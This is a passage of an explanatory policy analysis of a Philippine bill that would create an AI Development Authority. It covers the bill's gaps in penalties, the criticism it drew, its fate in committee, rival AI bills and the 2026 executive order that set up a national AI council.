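The penalties are the weakest part of the text. Under section 11, anyone who violates the act, including its "AI ethics principles and guidelines", faces the penalties in existing laws. The bill sets no fine or prison term of its own, and it does not list the ethics principles. Existing laws cannot contain a penalty for breaking AIDA's rules, because AIDA does not exist yet. Section 7 makes failure to register or comply a violation, subject to "applicable administrative penalties and sanctions", but does not specify any. It is unclear whether AIDA could set its own fines under that phrase.

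In October 2024 Barbers said AIDA would guard against the criminal use of AI, the danger he raised most often, and penalise those responsible. The bill creates no new offence for this, so someone who used AI to run a scam would face the same fraud and cybercrime charges as before. AIDA might still catch more offenders through its investigations.

### The explanatory note and the text

Barbers also described the bill as stricter on organisations than it is. In March 2023 he said that it required those who develop or deploy AI to carry out risk assessments and impact analyses first, and to give meaningful explanations of AI decisions. His description closely follows the bill's explanatory note, which has no legal force, but differs from the sections that would become law.

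| Subject | Explanatory note | Sections that would become law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Organisations must assess risks before deployment | AIDA's strategy is to include requirements for impact assessments |
| Explanations | Organisations must explain decisions made by AI | AIDA's strategy is to include requirements for transparency; no section mentions explanations |
| Bias | Provisions prevent discrimination and bias | No section mentions either; fairness is a general aim |
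| Personal data | Provisions protect it | AIDA must ensure compliance with the Data Privacy Act |
| Security | Provisions make AI systems safe and secure | AIDA must develop data security and cybersecurity standards |

Press reports by Cruz, in *Bill seeks development, regulation of AI technology*, and in *Philippine AI Bill Proposes Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave another version, in which AIDA itself would carry out the risk assessments. The refiled text does not assign the job to AIDA or to organisations. It leaves AIDA to write requirements later, and section 12 sets no deadline for the rules.

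### Criticism, and the case for a broad law

The central legal criticism came from Espinosa, who noted that House Bill 7396 had no specific provisions for putting AI regulation into operation. In the same column, Espinosa still welcomed the bill, along with two bills on deepfakes, because existing privacy and intellectual property laws did not cover all uses of AI.

The Commission on Human Rights, an independent state body, wanted Congress to put more into the law itself. Its *Position Paper on House Bills Promoting the Development and Regulation* recommended one consolidated act with human rights impact assessments before deployment, explainable decisions, continuous work against bias and an independent oversight body. AIDA would hardly count as independent, since a presidential appointee would run it and officials would fill most of its board. The commission's accompanying statement, *CHR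 issues position paper on promoting human rights-based approaches*, also stressed protecting workers from unemployment. The Barbers bill offers training but no protection for anyone who loses a job.

Another objection is that the country does not need a central AI regulator, at least at first. In *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines*, Ferrer and Tupaz (2026) argued that the central bank should supervise AI in lending and the labour department should supervise software that manages workers, because each agency already knows the risks in its field. They accepted that a central authority might take over later. They were writing about the AI bills of the 20th Congress in general, and much of their criticism does not apply to the Barbers bill because it concerns bills that copy the European Union's AI Act, with its risk categories and duties on the makers of powerful models.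 Two of their points do apply: the Barbers bill gives sector regulators no new role outside AIDA's board, and registration would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no presence in the Philippines.

The best defence of the bill is that AI changes faster than Congress can legislate. Barbers's own committee was still working on amendments to a 2002 drugs law in 2024. If Congress had written detailed technical rules for chatbots in 2023, it would probably have needed to rewrite them within a year or two, whereas an agency can revise its standards without a new act. A broad law would also have given the country a lead agency early, with power to collect information about who was using AI and for what.

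Some people who follow the subject support this approach. In *Shaping the Blueprint*, Florano, Marfil and colleagues (2026) polled participants at a UP forum on AI legislation that May. Of the 49 who answered, 40 preferred a framework law, which sets principles and creates institutions but leaves the detailed rules to agencies. The live poll covered only people who had chosen to attend, so it is weak evidence of wider public opinion. The question was also about AI legislation in general, and the forum was discussing a later bill.

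The same poll also counts against the Barbers bill, however. Thirty of 35 respondents wanted the law itself to define the minimum content of a right to explanation, and 24 of 26 wanted imprisonment among the penalties. The bill that the forum discussed does both while leaving much of the detail to a commission. It would also let people contest an automated decision and request human review, and it sets fines of 100,000 to 10 million pesos. A framework law can therefore be flexible and still contain definite rights and penalties, whereas the Barbers bill is flexible but leaves nearly everything else to AIDA.

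### An example: AI triage in a hospital

If a private hospital buys software that uses emergency patients' symptoms and vital signs to rank who should see a doctor first, the software is clearly an AI system under section 4. The hospital is an AI user, and probably also an AI developer, because the bill counts deployment as part of development.

The act would take effect 15 days after publication, but the hospital would have almost nothing new to do on that day. The act would not require it to test the software on its own patients, tell them that a computer had ranked them, or have a nurse check the ranking. The hospital could not register until AIDA had a board, staff and a registration system.

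The hospital would have to obey existing law whether or not the AI bill passed. The Data Privacy Act already covers patients' records. According to Mondaq's *Philippines seeks to find a footing in AI regulation*, the National Privacy Commission issued guidance in 2024 on how privacy law applies to AI, and organisations must register automated data processing with the commission.

There would be no requirements specific to AI triage until AIDA issued its rules. AIDA could require a licence, a certificate for the software, an impact assessment, security tests or a notice to patients. It could also decide that a hospital that merely buys a product need only register. The board would make these choices, and the health department would not be guaranteed a seat on it.

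If the hospital ignored the rules once they were in place, AIDA could investigate and find a violation, but the act contains no fine for it to impose. If the hospital also leaked patient records, it could face penalties under the Data Privacy Act, as it could today. If the software wrongly put a patient at the back of the queue and the patient died, the family could sue under ordinary civil law. But if the hospital's only fault was failing to explain the ranking, it might face no penalty, even if AIDA's rules required an explanation.

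## What became of the AI bill, and Barbers's other technology proposals, 2023 to 2026

### The bill in committee, 2023 to 2025

House Bill 7396 appears never to have left committee. The House Committee on Information and Communications Technology took it up at a hearing in May 2024, 14 months after Barbers filed it. According to ABS-CBN's *Govt agencies back creation of body to develop, regulate AI*, the agencies that agreed with the bill's provisions included the departments of information and communications technology (DICT), justice, education, agriculture, and interior and local government.

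The two departments closest to the subject had reservations. David Almirol Jr., a DICT undersecretary, said his department would need more money for AI. It had already dissolved the division responsible for emerging technologies because it lacked funds. The science department (DOST) recommended aligning the AI bills with existing laws on data privacy, cybercrime and consumer protection.

Monchito Ibrahim, who led the Alliance of Tech Innovators for the Nation, opposed creating a new agency at that point. He wanted Congress to strengthen the DICT instead, since it had no regulatory power, and called for a national programme to retrain workers. Dominic Ligot, the founder of Data Ethics PH, took no side on the agency but urged quick action because criminals were already using AI and the police were not equipped to respond.

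Almirol's remark was awkward for both Barbers and Ibrahim, because a government that had not kept one division running might not pay for either a new authority or a stronger DICT.

The committee agreed to form a technical working group, a smaller group that would combine the AI bills into a common text. Five months later Barbers was asking the House to prioritize his bill, Basilio reported in BusinessWorld. In *Solon renews bid to create ‘superbody’ to govern AI dev’t*, Barbers described AIDA as a multi-agency body, which fits the makeup of its board. His appeal suggests that the working group had made little progress, and there is no sign that it finished a merged bill before the Congress ended.

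Shortly before the May 2025 elections, Fulcrum's *Philippine AI governance* predicted that none of the AI bills was likely to pass in time and that members would have to file them again. House Bill 7396 lapsed when the 19th Congress ended that June.

House Bill 7396 and House Bill 7913, another AI bill from 2023, lapsed when that Congress ended, but Digital Policy Alert still lists both as "under deliberation". Its entry for House Bill 7396 records only the bill's introduction on 1 March 2023.

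### Bernadette Barbers and House Bill 73

Bernadette Barbers ran for her husband's seat in May 2025, also as a Nacionalista. She won with 124,526 votes to 99,856 for Jun Jun Egay of the Padajon Surigao Party. Her margin of about 11 percentage points was a quarter of his in 2022. She took office on 30 June and filed the AI measure that day as House Bill 73.

The text seems to have changed very little between the 2023 and 2025 bills, and the only certain change is the author's name. ABS-CBN's report on the 2024 hearing lists the main departments and agencies on the 2023 bill's board, and all of them are also on the 2025 board. Parts of the 2025 explanatory note match phrases that *Philippine AI Bill Proposes Agency for Artificial Intelligence* and Journal News took from the original.

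The new bill also reflects little of the hearing. It cites the Data Privacy Act but not the cybercrime or consumer protection laws that the science department had mentioned.

Policy Observatory lists House Bill 73 as pending since 29 July 2025, the day after the 20th Congress opened. It can stay pending until that Congress ends in mid-2028.

### Rival bills in the 20th Congress

Bernadette Barbers, a first-term member, faced many competing AI bills. By June 2026, legislators had filed about 40 in the House and seven in the Senate, according to Rappler's *How AI governance is taking shape in the Philippines* (2026). *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* counted at least 50 measures that month, but its count included resolutions.

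One of her rivals was Ferdinand Martin Romualdez, who had been speaker throughout the 19th Congress. He and two colleagues filed House Bill 13, *An Act Establishing a Regulatory Framework* (Philippine House of Representatives, 2025). It divides the work among several bodies, whereas the Barbers bill gives it all to AIDA.

| Subject | House Bill 73 (Barbers) | House Bill 13 (Romualdez) |
|---|---|---|
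| Policy | AIDA, under the Office of the President | A council of experts, under the DICT |
| Enforcement | AIDA | A board of six officials, with the DICT secretary as chair |
| Research | AIDA | A national research centre attached to the DICT |
| Investigations | A general power to investigate | Subpoenas, inspections and "automation auditors" |
| Fines | Only the penalties in existing laws | The board can impose and collect fines |
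| Rights of the public | A way to complain | Notice that AI is in use, an explanation, and a human alternative where appropriate |

House Bill 13 is much more specific. It would require hospitals with AI triage software to tell patients about it, and the software would have to be tested before use.

The bill also has its own weaknesses. Its enforcement board would have to act unanimously, so one official could block a fine. Inspectors could not examine trade secrets, which might include the parts of a system they most needed to see. The DICT secretary would chair both the enforcement board and the research centre's board, so the bill only partly separates regulating AI from promoting it.

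Although the two bills are structured differently, they define an "AI system" in almost identical words, and their explanatory notes make many of the same points in much the same order. According to House Bill 13, Keith Micah Tan and Juan Carlos Atayde filed it in the previous Congress. Tan introduced his version, House Bill 7913, two months after Barbers filed his. The shared wording may have come from Barbers, or both bills may have drawn on an older text.

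Tan's bill placed the council under the science department, according to GMA Network's *Congress urged to pass national AI policy*. House Bill 13 and four related House bills would instead put it under the DICT, while Senate Bill 852 would put a similar council under the science department, according to Rappler's *What is the proposed Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence?* (2026).

The House bills in that group would also have the labour department run a programme to help people whose jobs AI replaces, with separation pay that rises with length of service, whereas the Barbers bill offers workers only training.

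Other members proposed different designs. Raymond Adrian Salceda's House Bill 57, *An Act Instituting the National Artificial Intelligence Code of the Philippines*, would create a Bureau of Artificial Intelligence Systems inside the DICT. House Bill 2827 centres on a bill of rights for AI, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Bill of rights law needed as Philippines moves deeper into AI sphere* (2026). One of its authors, Migz Villafuerte, chaired the House technology committee, as the Manila Bulletin's *Bicol solons back PBBM's call for AI regulatory framework* (2025) noted.

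A later measure, House Bill 9582, also uses the name AIDA. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it would create an Artificial Intelligence Development Authority attached to the science department, set stricter requirements for high-risk systems, and ban certain uses of AI. Barbers's bill has no risk categories or banned uses, so the two bills share little beyond a central authority and its name.

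### The merged House bill

The House committee again chose to combine the bills. Javier Miguel Benitez, a representative from Negros Occidental, led the working group. Bayoran reports in *Benitez unveils roadmap to unblock AI Innovation* that in January 2026 Benitez presented a 24-month legislative plan to deal with what he called the "Pilot Trap", in which AI projects stall as prototypes. The committee discussed the legislation with outside experts on 12 March.

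By the end of June, Benitez had a substitute bill that merged 26 bills, three resolutions and a privilege speech (a member's floor speech on a matter of public concern). The Manila Times (2026) reported that he told a business summit, "We should not stifle innovation, but we regulate the risk." House Bill 73 is probably one of the 26 bills, since it covers the same subject.

The working group held its second meeting on 13 July. There, a University of the Philippines team presented the results of its May forum, according to UP CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives*. The forum had discussed the substitute bill, which would create an AI commission.

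The House's main text therefore still included a dedicated AI body, but with firmer rules around it than Barbers had proposed. There is no sign that the full House had voted on the substitute by early December 2026.

The Senate had made no more progress. Its members were still filing new bills in November, when Senator Erwin Tulfo proposed amending the Labor Code to protect workers whom AI might displace, according to *Bill vs AI job displacement filed* (Servallos, 2026).

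### The president's AI council

Marcos acted on AI faster than Congress did. He approved a national AI strategy on 20 May 2025, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. approves national AI strategy*. About six weeks later, Bernadette Barbers filed a bill that would task AIDA with writing one. The science department launched a national centre for AI research in February 2026.

The economic planning department, DEPDev, then drafted a framework for governing AI. Its secretary, Arsenio Balisacan, said in September that the framework was more or less finished and that Marcos had asked for changes to make it more workable and flexible. The science department and the DICT would keep running their own AI programmes, according to *AI governance framework coming*.

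On 12 November 2026 Marcos signed Executive Order 131, which adopted the framework and created a National Artificial Intelligence Council that reports directly to the president. The executive secretary, who heads the president's office, chairs the council, and the DEPDev secretary is vice-chair. The framework covers ethics, standards, the resources that AI policy needs, and policy tools matched to the level of risk, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026).

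The council will coordinate and supervise the government's AI work. Europa Press' *El presidente filipino ordena adoptar un marco nacional de la IA* (2026) reported that presidential spokesperson Claire Castro said the aim was to give that work a "unified direction". This addresses much of Barbers's 2024 complaint that no national agency was handling AI systematically. The council is also close to the president, where Barbers wanted AIDA to be.

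But the council differs from AIDA because it rests on an executive order rather than a law. An executive order can direct government departments, but requiring private companies to hold a licence, or fining those that refuse, would generally need an act of Congress. A later president could also revoke the order. At the start of December 2026 the Philippines had a national AI strategy and a council to coordinate it, but no general AI law and no separate AI regulator.

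### Online disinformation and social media

Barbers made most of his other technology proposals in his last months in the House, soon after a spliced video falsely showed him admitting to being a drug lord. An account called Anonymous Surigao posted the video on 6 December 2024, and fact-checkers debunked it.

Splicing needs only ordinary editing software, and accounts of the video do not mention AI. Barbers's AI bill would probably not have helped him, because AIDA would have regulated AI systems, not doctored videos in general.

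Three House committees began a joint inquiry into internet trolls and disinformation in early 2025. Barbers did not chair it. Ellen Tordesillas testified at the hearing on 4 February. She co-founded VERA Files, which had twice corrected Barbers's statements about drug-war deaths. According to the Manila Bulletin, she said that no amount of blogging or vlogging could turn a social media personality into a legitimate journalist.

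Around the same time, Barbers was considering a law that would require social media platforms to get a franchise to operate. In the Philippines, a franchise is a special law that permits one company to provide a service, and broadcasters already need one. The idea does not appear to have become a bill.

A franchise would give Congress leverage over foreign platforms. Congress could require a company to keep a local office or act against scams, and threaten not to renew its franchise if it refused. This would partly address a weakness of the AI bill, which has no obvious way to make a foreign developer register.

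Politicians could, however, use the same power against speech they disliked. In 2020 ABS-CBN, then the country's largest broadcaster, lost its free-to-air channels after its franchise expired and a House committee refused to grant a new one. A platform that needed Congress's permission might be too quick to remove criticism of legislators. Foreign ownership would also be a difficulty, because the constitution reserves public utility franchises for companies that are at least 60 percent Filipino-owned. The law would have to put platforms such as Facebook in some other category.

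In June 2026, after Barbers had left, the House took a different approach and passed a bill against troll farms, networks of fake accounts and foreign influence operations. The bill also covers AI-generated or manipulated media that people release without disclosure in order to mislead the public, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026). Media advocates feared that an anti-disinformation law would threaten free speech and asked lawmakers to put a comprehensive AI framework first, as Eco-Business' *Philippine anti-online disinformation bill feared to threaten freedom of speech* reported.

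### A bill on deuterium

In January 2025 Barbers said he had filed a bill to develop the country's deuterium deposits to address high fuel and energy prices, the Manila Bulletin reported. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that makes up a tiny share of the hydrogen in all seawater, is a possible fuel for nuclear fusion. Fusion reactors are still experimental, so even a large supply would not have lowered energy prices in 2025.
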